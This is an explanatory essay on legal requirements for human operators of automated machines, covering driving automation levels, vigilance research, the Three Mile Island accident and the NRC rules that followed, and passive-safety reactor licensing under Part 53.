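# Human oversight in automated transport and nuclear reactor control: what the law requires and what it teaches

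## What it means for the law to require a human operator

The law requires a human operator for many machines that can kill people, such as a driver at the wheel of a car, two pilots on a flight deck, or licensed staff in the control room of a nuclear reactor. Most of these requirements date from a time when the operator ran the machine. Automation has since taken over much of that work, and the operator's job has shifted to watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. Regulators therefore have to decide what the operator is there to do and whether a person could do it.

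Suppose an automated car needs human help once every 10,000 miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the driver would wait about 333 hours between interventions, which is more than eight working weeks. The driver has nothing to do during that time except stay ready, and may then have a few seconds to understand the situation and act. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable, the wait grows to about 3,333 hours and the job of watching becomes harder. A law that requires only a driver is met whether or not that person could still take over after such a wait.

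### Five requirements

A rule on human operators can require five different things. It can require a person to be present. It can require that person to be qualified and fit for duty, through licences, training, medical checks and limits on working hours. It can require the manufacturer or the operating company to show the operator the important information in a form they can take in. It can require that the operator has enough time and authority to act. And it can make the operator liable for the result. Legislators can impose any one of these without the rest, and presence and liability are probably the easiest to write down and check.

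Of the law's requirements, an operator's presence and liability do the least for safety on their own. Sterz and colleagues (2024) hold that a human overseer of an AI system is effective if and only if they understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene, and share the goals of the oversight. An operator can be present and liable without meeting any of these conditions. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, build on that account and catalogue ways human oversight fails. Many of these failures have causes outside the operator's control, such as a late warning, too little time to react, incomprehensible output or insufficient power to intervene.

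A system can meet some requirements for a human operator and fail others, as a collision at sea shows. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the captain of the US destroyer *John McCain* learned to distrust an error-prone new navigation system and ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed safeguards and let helmsmen pass steering control from one station to another without noticing. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither of two helmsmen saw it. In August 2017 the ship turned unexpectedly, seemed impossible to steer and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship had a captain, helmsmen on watch and a clear line of responsibility, but no display that made plain who was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version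 of the same system. Madeleine Elish calls a person in his position, who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, a moral crumple zone.

### Driving levels and the person's job

For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the automation does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
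| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road the whole time and corrects |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task within stated limits | May stop watching, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does the whole task within stated limits and brings itself to safety if something fails | Nothing, while the car stays within those limits |
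| 5 | Does the whole task in all conditions | Nothing, though the car may still offer the option to drive |

Level 2 is driver assistance. From Level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that do the whole driving task within the system's limits. A Level 3 car gives a takeover request when the person must resume driving. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition unaided, usually by stopping in the least dangerous place within reach. The levels describe what the system can do. Crootof and colleagues point out that they do not determine whether a person will be involved, because the occupant of a Level 5 car with a steering wheel may still have legal reasons to use it.

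The person can therefore have one of several jobs, each with different needs. A controller operates the vehicle continuously and learns at once what each action did. A supervisor lets the automation act and must notice, unprompted, when it goes wrong, which depends on the supervisor's attention and on the display. A fallback may do other things until asked to take over, and then needs enough seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends advice or information but does not steer or brake. This help is of little use unless the vehicle can wait safely for it. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time, and is therefore a controller.

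Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to draw a related distinction. They separate a person who can only let a process run or stop it, which they call trivial monitoring, from one who makes a single choice at the end and one who works with the machine throughout. In their analysis, the monitor is especially prone to fatigue, deference and a lack of courage to stop the process. They prefer setups with more human involvement, but in a car at speed, the time available to think limits how often a person can contribute.

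### Why watching is hard

Systematic research on how well people keep watch began in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay had to spot German submarines on their screens. Despite extensive training and strong motivation, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried out. In his experiments, published in 1948, people watched a clock-like display that advanced in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Shorter spells, breaks and feedback improved performance.

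Later researchers found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many tasks. It is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. But when Adams and his associates gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch at once, performance hardly declined over several hours, though the watchers missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, the decline began at the first signal. The chapter does not resolve this conflict.

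Much of the decrement occurs because observers become less willing to report signals, rather than less able to detect them. Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can tell a signal from background (sensitivity, written d′) from how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one (the criterion). Researchers compute sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real signals reported, F is the share of non-signals reported by mistake, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. An observer might begin a watch with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 and end it with H = 0.69 and F = 0.07. In both cases d′ is about 2, but by the end the observer wants more evidence before reporting a signal and so misses about twice as many. Many experiments show this kind of shift, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Real losses of sensitivity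 seem to occur mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals and a fast stream of events.

A driver supervising a car that needs intervention once every 333 hours will find that nearly everything that looks odd on the road is harmless, and will learn to leave the car alone. That habit is reasonable for 332 of those hours, but not for the one in which the driver must intervene. It is uncertain how far the laboratory figures apply to this driver, because an experiment needs enough signals in a session to measure a detection rate, while the driver would face about one in two months. But detection in the laboratory got worse as signals became rarer, so the results give no reason for optimism.

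Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, over contrary evidence, adds to the problem. A supervisor with this bias may be alert, see the hazard, and assume that the car has detected it too. Telling people that the machine makes mistakes seems to help little. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), cited by Crootof and colleagues, tested warnings about an algorithm's limitations and found limited effects. Deliberately distrusting the machine can prevent a disaster, but it also carries risks. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged, rightly and against his orders, that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. The captain of the *John McCain* also distrusted his machine, and because of that distrust the ship was in the mode that made its collision possible.

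*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on industrial process control, is the classic account of how automation affects the operator. It starts from a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer did not know how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and the operator may have little support in doing them. Broadly, the operator must still monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

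Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, in few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After monitoring for long enough, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the plant's state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to develop this understanding, whereas someone who takes over from a failed automatic system has to act at once on very little information. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average.

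She is equally doubtful about monitoring. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly eventless display for more than about half an hour. That overstates his results, which show a drop and then a slower decline rather than a collapse, but the practical advice not to rely on an unaided watcher to catch a rare event quickly still holds.

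Her remedies depend on how fast things go wrong and whether the process can simply stop. Shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. A person can work out what is happening when a failure develops over minutes, but a failure that takes a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Operators who may have to take over need regular hands-on control or simulator practice, so the systems that fail least may need the most spending on training.

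*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's argument to human factors engineering, the discipline of designing equipment, tasks and training around what people can reliably perceive, decide and do. Its practitioners tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability and try to control it with training, procedures, design and more automation. Yet few of these measures would work if people did not adapt them to circumstances, and a rule that reduces the operator to pressing buttons wastes that ability.

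### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed for the designers of air traffic control what people do better, such as improvising, and what machines do better, such as repeating a task without tiring. Such lists became known as MABA-MABA, from "men are better at, machines are better at". Bainbridge reported the objection that they ignore how people and machines work together and how dividing the work affects the person's skill and motivation. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, extended this objection to legislation. In five case studies, from railway safety to robocalls, she found that lawmakers who responded to automation by simply adding or removing a human ended up further from their own goals.

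Crootof and colleagues call the legislative version of the mistake the MABA-MABA trap. Policymakers add a human to make up for a machine's weakness and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. The approach appeals to them because its premises are partly true and because they are used to regulating identifiable people. Consider a car that follows curves well but cannot interpret debris on the road. A legislator who falls into this trap requires the car to hand control to the driver whenever there is debris. People handle the unexpected better than software, but not milliseconds before a crash, and the handover may cause delay or error. Liability law can make this worse, because a developer whose software hands over control just before impact has a better chance of shifting the blame to the driver.

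Adding a person can still help. In Michigan, a later audit found that an automated system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims was wrong in 93 percent of the cases it decided alone. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent of the alleged frauds were errors. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of what reviewers contributed, but it suggests that a reviewer can prevent many mistakes and still leave an unacceptable system. Jones gives a more encouraging example from chess, although chess players do not have to take over from a machine at the last second. In a 2005 online tournament, two amateurs with computers beat both a supercomputer and teams of grandmasters because they worked better with their machines.

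Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the human-machine system as a whole. Lawmakers should begin by stating what the person is for. The article lists nine roles, including correcting errors, acting as a backstop when the machine breaks down, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, absorbing liability and preserving a job. These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the outcome, someone who only explains a decision must understand it, and someone kept on to absorb liability needs no power at all. That last case is a good reason to make regulators and manufacturers state the purpose openly. Rules should then cover the interface, the training, the handover, how the system fails safely and the organisation around the operator, and require testing before use and records afterwards.

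The article offers three American regulatory models. Rail regulators write detailed design criteria into the regulations. Nuclear regulators impose a general duty to apply human factors engineering, a legacy of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and leave the details to long guidelines. The Food and Drug Administration requires human factors testing for certain medical devices and gives even looser guidance. The article presents all three as successes, but its account of them describes what the rules require and gives no accident rates to show that they work. It also concedes that such heavy regulation may be harder to justify where mistakes do not injure people.

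That concession explains why reactors and transport are good places to look. Crootof and colleagues found that law generally neglects research into human-machine systems, and that the notable exceptions are largely in these fields, whose machines "can crash or otherwise kill people". The danger gave regulators a reason to specify, over decades, who must be at the controls, with what training and which displays. It is also why investigators reconstruct serious accidents, often to the second, which makes it possible to compare the assumptions behind a rule with what the operator saw and did. Oversight duties in AI law are mostly newer and vaguer, and a wrong decision about a loan or a benefit seldom leads to an inquiry. The accident record is biased, however, because investigators write up the occasions when people failed, while the many occasions when an operator quietly put something right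 are documented far less.

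## Reactor control rooms after Three Mile Island

Many American rules on what a reactor operator must see, know and be able to do stem from the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The plant's second unit, TMI-2, was a pressurized water reactor. In this type, pumps drive water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid, and steam generators pass the heat to a separate water circuit that drives the turbine. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, about 6 percent of full power at first and still about 1 percent some hours later, so the reactor is safe only while it is being cooled. TMI-2 shut down automatically within about ten seconds, but the cooling then went wrong.

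### The accident

At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Less heat could leave the reactor, so the pressure rose. This opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank in which steam above the water keeps the pressure steady. The reactor shut down and the pressure fell. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

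The control panel had a light for this valve, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed and, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission), did not heed other signs of a leak. They could have stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until they closed the block valve.

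A second fault also took up the operators' attention. Backup pumps had started to feed the steam generators, but a closed valve on each of the two supply lines blocked the water. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noted that the pumps were running but missed the two lights that showed the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The crew took eight minutes to find and open the closed valves.

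Meanwhile the falling pressure had triggered high-pressure injection, an emergency system that pumped in water at about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which usually works. But a valve at the top of the pressurizer was open, so water surged up towards the opening, and steam forming in the core pushed more water after it. The level in the pressurizer rose while the reactor as a whole was losing water. The operators had learned in training to keep that level within limits and to avoid "going solid", which means letting the pressurizer fill with water and lose its steam cushion, so they cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute.

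More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Several instruments went off scale, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Alarms meant little even on an ordinary day. A shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that he had never seen fewer than 52 lit.

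The leak went on for more than two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor had the block valve closed. By then much of the core had been out of the water. The Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. But little of the most dangerous material escaped. The plant released 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine, while about 500,000 times as much stayed in the reactor's cooling circuit.

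### What the Kemeny Commission found

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. The automatic system had responded correctly, but the operators overrode it by reducing the injection flow. Had they left it at full flow, the core would have survived even with the relief valve stuck open.

The Commission then asked why trained people had done this, and found that their training was deficient, some of the key procedures were inadequate and the control room was confusing. Had the inquiry stopped at the operators' actions, it would have made them a moral crumple zone. The engineering firm that designed the plant had never systematically evaluated how well the control room would work in a serious accident. During design, it had recognised the danger of too many alarms but left the problem unsolved. After an incident in April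 1978, a TMI-2 operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility took no corrective action.

The most damaging finding was that neither the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had passed clear instructions on to plants after a similar accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. There too the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the injection. The reactor was at only 9 percent power and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious followed. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel. An NRC official pointed out the likely operator error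 in January 1978, and an engineer at another utility analysed the misleading pressurizer level.

The NRC's reviews had also dealt mostly with the sudden break of a large pipe, even though a 1974 government study had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could end equally badly. The Commission noted that, based on the study's figures, an accident like the one at Three Mile Island was to be expected within the about 400 reactor-years that American plants had run.

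Judged by the five requirements a law can make of a human operator, the operators at TMI-2 were present, licensed and in command of the controls, and they had the authority to intervene and used it. But they did not correctly understand the plant's condition, and no rule had required anyone to check whether the control room could give them the information to do so.

### The rules that answered it

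In 1980 the NRC issued NUREG-0737, a list of required changes for existing plants. It wrote many of the same requirements into section 50.34(f) of its regulations for later applicants.

| What went wrong in 1979 | What the NRC then required |
|---|---|
| The panel light showed the closing signal and not the valve's position | Direct indication in the control room of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed |
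| The crew could not tell that the core was losing its water | A safety parameter display, which brings a small set of vital measurements together, and a clear indication of inadequate core cooling |
| Alarms flooded the crew and key indicators were behind the panel | A review of control room design against human factors principles |
| Procedures depended on identifying the fault correctly | Symptom-based emergency procedures |
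| The training simulator could not reproduce the accident | Simulators that model the control room correctly and can simulate small leaks |
| The crew misread the plant and had no engineer on shift to question its reading | A shift technical adviser with engineering training |
| The lesson of Davis-Besse never reached the operators | Procedures for passing on operating experience |

Perhaps the deepest change was the move to symptom-based procedures. Earlier procedures each covered one event, so the crew had to diagnose what had happened before it could choose the instructions, and a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. Symptom-based procedures start from what the crew can measure, such as whether the core is covered and whether heat is leaving it, and tell the crew how to restore those functions whatever the cause. At TMI-2, comparing the reactor water's temperature with its pressure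 would have shown the crew that the water was at boiling point, which was reason enough to keep the injection running.

The case for the technical adviser is weaker. The adviser was meant to assess the plant as a whole, away from the controls. But the Kemeny Commission found that TMI's management and engineers had also struggled to analyse events, and that long delays followed even after supervisors took charge. An engineer looking at the same panel might have made the same mistake. In 1985 the NRC allowed plants to combine the adviser's job with that of a senior operator, which saves a post but removes some of the adviser's independence.

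No American power reactor has had a comparable accident in the well over 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. If the earlier rate was one accident per 400 reactor-years, about ten more would have been expected. But a single accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and equipment, maintenance and management also changed over the same period, so we cannot tell from this record how much the control room rules contributed.

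### Who may run a reactor

The NRC's rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 55 requires an individual licence for anyone who operates a reactor's controls and a senior licence for anyone who directs those operators. *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (Part 50) defines controls as apparatus whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power level. This narrow definition probably excludes the block valve at TMI-2. The licence examination is much broader and covers cooling systems, instruments and emergency procedures.

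Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, part of it on a simulator, and must pass a medical examination. A licence lasts six years. To keep it, an operator follows a requalification programme in cycles of at most two years, with a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. The operator must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to the job. These rules address the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Regular shifts keep operators familiar with the plant's normal state, and the simulator lets them practise for emergencies that most will never meet at work.

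The NRC estimates that reporting and recordkeeping under Part 55 take 171,299 hours a year for 94 respondents, or about 1,800 hours each, which is roughly one full-time job.

Section 50.54(k) requires a licensed operator or senior operator to be at the controls at all times while the reactor is operating. Section 50.54(m) adds a table of minimum crews, based on how many reactors a site has, how many are operating and how many control rooms they share. A site with one reactor and one control room must have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift while the reactor is running. One senior operator must be in the control room, and another licensed person must be at the controls. The other two may be elsewhere on the site. Once the reactor is in cold shutdown, the minimum falls to one senior operator and one operator. Two running reactors require two senior operators and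 three operators if they share a control room, or three senior operators and four operators if they have separate ones. The table covers only licensed operators, so security staff and the workers who operate equipment around the plant are additional.

Part 26 limits working hours to reduce fatigue. An operator may work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, normally with a break of at least 10 hours between shifts and one of 34 hours in any nine days. Further rules limit average hours over several weeks, because working the maximum every week would exhaust people. A manager may waive a limit when necessary for safety or security, but a supervisor must first assess the worker face to face. These limits are easier to check than a general duty to be alert, because an inspector can use a timesheet. However, they cannot guarantee that a rested operator will still be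 attentive in the tenth hour of a quiet night shift.

### Designing and testing the control room

General Design Criterion 19, one of the basic design requirements in Part 50, requires a control room from which the crew can run the plant safely in normal conditions and keep it safe in an accident. The crew must be able to stay there without receiving more than 5 rem (50 millisieverts) of radiation over the whole accident. The plant must also have equipment outside the control room for shutting down the reactor, in case something such as a fire forces the crew to leave.

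The criterion predates the Three Mile Island accident, and TMI-2 had the kind of control room it requires. It requires that operators be able to act from the room but does not address whether they will know which action to take. NUREG-0711, the guide that NRC reviewers use to assess human factors engineering, does address this. Its twelve elements follow a design from the first plans to operation.

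The applicant begins by reviewing problems at earlier plants. Designers then list the functions that keep the plant safe and decide which to give to people, which to machines and which to both. For each task within the human functions, they work out what information the person needs, how fast, and what else that person will be doing. They base staffing, displays, procedures and training on this analysis, and give special attention throughout to the actions that matter most to safety. This order of work guards against the MABA-MABA trap because a designer who assigns a leftover task to the operator has to show that somebody can do it.

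Engineers first check that the displays and controls match the task analysis and follow human factors guidelines. In the next stage, called integrated system validation, real operating crews work through normal operation, equipment failures and accidents on a full-scale simulator. The applicant sets the criteria for passing beforehand, and evaluators record what the crews did, how long they took, how heavy their workload was and whether they understood the plant's state. The applicant has to resolve any serious problem and may have to change the design and test again. After the plant opens, its owner keeps monitoring performance.

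Validation of this kind could have exposed the problem with the valve light before construction if the scenarios had included a stuck relief valve. The choice of scenarios matters as much as the realism of the simulator, and in the 1970s both the manufacturer and the regulator were thinking about large pipe breaks.

### Counting on an operator to act in time

A credited human action is an operator action that a safety analysis counts on to prevent or limit an accident. In the basic test, the time available for the action must exceed the time required by a margin that allows for slow crews, distractions and errors in the analysis. The time available runs from the first clear signal to the last moment at which the action still works. The time required is how long a crew needs to notice the signal, work out what it means, decide what to do and carry out the action.

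As an illustration, suppose a pipe leaks and the core will be damaged unless cooling flow returns within 40 minutes. The first alarm sounds after 2 minutes, and flow returns 3 minutes after a worker opens a certain valve. The time available is therefore 40 − 2 − 3 = 35 minutes. In simulator runs and walk-throughs, a typical crew needs 2 minutes to confirm the alarm, 9 to reach a diagnosis with the procedure, 2 to decide and give the order, and 10 to get a worker to the valve and open it. The time required is 23 minutes, so the margin is 12 minutes. The slowest crew takes 30 minutes, which reduces the margin to 5.

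Now suppose that a faulty sensor delays the alarm by 10 minutes. The time available falls to 25 minutes. A typical crew still succeeds with 2 minutes to spare, but the slowest one fails. Analysts can express the difference as a probability. If crew times have a median of 23 minutes and their logarithms follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, the chance of being too late is

P = 1 − Φ(ln(time available / 23) / 0.25),

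where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. The result is about 5 percent with the prompt alarm and about 37 percent with the late one. An average crew passes in both cases, which is why an average alone is a poor basis for credit.

Several countries, including Germany and Sweden, have used a simpler convention. Designers must assume that operators do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes of an accident, and must automate whatever the plant needs before then. In the example, if the crew could not start sending a worker to the valve until 30 minutes after the first alarm, the valve would open at minute 42, five minutes too late. The designer would have to automate the valve or slow the accident. The American approach allows credit for quicker actions if the applicant can demonstrate them. This avoids some automation that might itself fail, but an optimistic estimate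 can do more damage than it would under the 30-minute rule. The 30-minute limit is arbitrary but much easier to enforce.

Neither method prevents operators from acting quickly on a wrong diagnosis. The TMI-2 crew had plenty of time to close the block valve; Davis-Besse's operators had closed theirs in about 20 minutes. But the TMI-2 operators throttled the injection within minutes because they had quickly misdiagnosed the problem. A timing test measures only whether operators can take the right action soon enough. The 30-minute convention limits what designers may count on, so it does not in itself stop an operator from interfering early.

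### Authority to break the rules

The operating limits in a reactor's licence are legally binding, but no one writing them can foresee every emergency. Section 50.54(x), which the NRC adopted in 1983, therefore allows a plant to take reasonable action that departs from its licence conditions or technical specifications. The action must be immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would give equivalent protection. A licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. After a plant has permanently shut down, the approval may instead come from a certified fuel handler, whom Part 50 describes as a non-licensed operator who has qualified through an approved training programme.

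The word "apparent" matters for liability because the senior operator has not broken the rule if an engineer later finds a lawful alternative that nobody could readily have seen at the time. The plant must report a departure from its technical specifications to the NRC within an hour, so the NRC can promptly scrutinize the decision. Airline captains have a similar emergency power.

The provision gives an operator power but not an understanding of the system, and Sterz and colleagues list both among the conditions of effective oversight. The TMI-2 crew shut off a working safety system without needing any extra authority.

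### How crews perform in simulators

Serious accidents are too rare to be used to measure crew reliability, so researchers use simulators. One of the most useful experiments is the International HRA Empirical Study, whose results the NRC published between 2009 and 2014. HRA is human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will fail at a task. Fourteen licensed crews worked through accidents at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, while teams of analysts used descriptions of the scenarios to predict where the crews would have trouble.

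In one scenario, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crew had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it. When the signs were clear, 13 of the 14 crews did so within the 20-minute limit. In a harder version, a steam line also broke and the usual radiation signals were missing, and seven of the 14 crews missed the 25-minute limit. The operators had the same licences and training in both versions, so a single figure for "operator reliability" would not have described their performance in either one.

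Later in the harder version, the researchers recreated a problem close to the one in 1979. A relief valve failed to close fully after the crew had used it. None of the seven crews whose display showed the valve as closed ordered the block valve shut within five minutes, while all seven whose display showed it as open did. The researchers chose the five-minute limit, and missing it would not by itself have damaged a core. Even so, after thirty years of better procedures and training, a false indicator could still mislead crews. The result supports the rule on direct valve indication, but crews still depend on that indication being correct.

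Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) observed up to 11 crews at each of two American plants in difficult simulated emergencies that the procedures did not quite fit. Crews that formed their own view of the situation could handle aspects that the written steps did not fully cover. *The ironies of human factors* similarly argues that procedures work partly because people adapt them. Even with symptom-based procedures, which reduce the need for an early diagnosis, somebody still has to notice when the prescribed steps are not working.

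These experiments are better at revealing weaknesses than at proving reliability. If 14 crews all succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. To estimate rates that low, analysts have to rely on models and judgment, and in the Halden study different teams of analysts sometimes reached very different estimates for the same action. Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to happen, which removes most of the vigilance problem, so the results probably overstate how well crews perform at the start of an accident.

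### The dispute over the rules and the 2026 proposals

Developers of new reactors object that the staffing table sets the minimum crew by the number of reactors and control rooms, regardless of how much work a design gives its operators. A plant that needs little operator action in an accident must therefore meet the same minimum or obtain an exemption. Human factors researchers worry more that compliance can take the place of understanding, because a plant may have the prescribed crew, displays and procedures and still face a combination of events that nobody tested. The developers' objection is strong for designs unlike the existing fleet, and the NRC has written separate frameworks for them, Parts 53 and 57. It is weaker for large conventional reactors, because their safety analysis still depends on operators' actions.

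The NRC is now revising its regulations under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 and which directed the agency to revise its rules wholesale. The largest resulting package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, appeared on 1 July 2026. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 measures in the 553-page package and reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to put a final rule before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

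The July proposal would amend Part 50 but neither Part 55, on operators' licences, nor Part 26, on fitness for duty. The NRC's list of major changes includes nothing on minimum crews or on the emergency authority in section 50.54(x). The proposal could still affect control rooms, because it would explicitly allow applicants to deviate from the General Design Criteria, including Criterion 19, without an exemption. Nieh told reporters that exemptions were "inefficient" and "not predictable", according to POWER. The change would make it easier to license a plant that keeps its operators safe and informed in a new way, and would make more depend on the NRC's judgment of whether the alternative is good enough. The package separately discusses Criterion 19 in connection with more highly enriched fuel, alongside a section on radiation doses after an accident, so that discussion probably concerns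 the dose limit for control room staff.

Other proposals would change the rules for operators themselves. The NRC announced a revision of Part 55 in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), slides for a panel in February. It had already merged its test of general reactor knowledge into each plant's written examination and tied the grading of operating tests more closely to safety significance. On 11 September it published a second broad proposal, for existing plants as well as new applicants. One aim of that proposal, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), is more flexibility in licensing control room staff. This is probably the revision announced in February. The NRC's *modernizing security requirements* (2026), a proposal from June, would change the drug and alcohol testing rules in Part 26.

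The effect on safety depends on which requirements the NRC relaxes. Removing a duplicate written test would probably do little harm. Reducing simulator practice would be more serious, because operators have almost no other chance to learn how an accident looks from the control room. A crew that has never seen the pressurizer level rise during a leak is in much the same position as the crew at TMI-2.

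## Reactors designed to be safe without operator action

The table that sets minimum crews for American reactors covers sites with up to three reactors. NuScale Power, an Oregon company, designed a plant with up to twelve and wanted to run them all from one control room. Each is a small pressurized water reactor that sits in a pool shared with the others. If a reactor loses its normal cooling, valves open, steam condenses on the inside of a steel containment vessel, and the heat passes through the steel into the pool. This requires no pumps or operator action. NuScale's analysis of design-basis accidents, the postulated accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand, therefore included no credited human actions.

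NuScale argued that crew size should depend on the crew's work rather than the number of reactors. Under NRC guidance from 2005, an applicant seeking an exemption from the staffing table analyses the operators' tasks and workload, then tests the proposed crew. NuScale built a simulator of its twelve-reactor control room and ran crews through scenarios in which several reactors needed attention at once. Observers assessed the crews much as they would in an integrated system validation. The NRC first accepted six licensed operators, three of them senior, for twelve reactors. NuScale then ran trials with smaller crews, and in 2021 the agency approved a crew of three with no separate shift technical adviser. A conventional plant with a single reactor needs four licensed people.

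Too few crews took part to show that serious mistakes are rare. That matters less for NuScale than it would have for TMI-2, because the trials had to show that three people could keep track of the plant, not that they could rescue it. But operators could still affect the outcome of an accident. NuScale's risk assessment identified two important human actions, both ways of adding water after several safety systems had failed. In 2020 the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also raised a problem with the passive cooling. Boron dissolved in the water helps keep the reactor shut down. As steam boiled off and condensed, water with little boron in it could collect outside the core, and an operator who then restored the normal flow might push that water into the core and restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design to mix the water better.

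### Two classes of plant

NuScale had to argue for an exception to a rule written for other reactors. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework that would suit any reactor technology by the end of 2027. The agency finished more than a year early, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). It published the framework, Part 53, on 30 March 2026, and the rule took effect on 29 April. In its reply to the public, the NRC (2026) counted 915 comments in 152 submissions. Two commenters together sent more than 50 of the submissions.

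Part 53 divides plants into two classes instead of using a staffing table (Section 53.725 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, 2026). A self-reliant-mitigation facility limits the effects of an accident without human help. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, and its operators and senior operators need individual licences, much as they do today. The NRC decides a plant's class when it approves the operating licence.

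A self-reliant plant must meet all five criteria in section 53.800, *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026). Three of them apply nearly the same requirement to different analyses. First, the plant must meet its basic safety limits without credited human action, both in design-basis accidents and in the other events its licence covers. Second, a probabilistic risk assessment or another systematic study of risk must show that the plant copes with every analysed event without human help. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often each chain of failures would occur and what it would lead to. Third, the designers' allocation of functions must not assign a credited action to a person. The overlap is useful because one analysis may include a human action that another leaves out.

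The fourth criterion requires the plant to rely only on safety features that no credible human error, whether an action or an omission, could disable. It also requires that no equipment failure could credibly create a need for manual operation. Designers can satisfy this criterion through physics, for instance with fuel that loses reactivity as it heats up, or through engineered protection, such as an interlock that blocks a dangerous command. TMI-2 would have failed this criterion because its operators could throttle the emergency injection.

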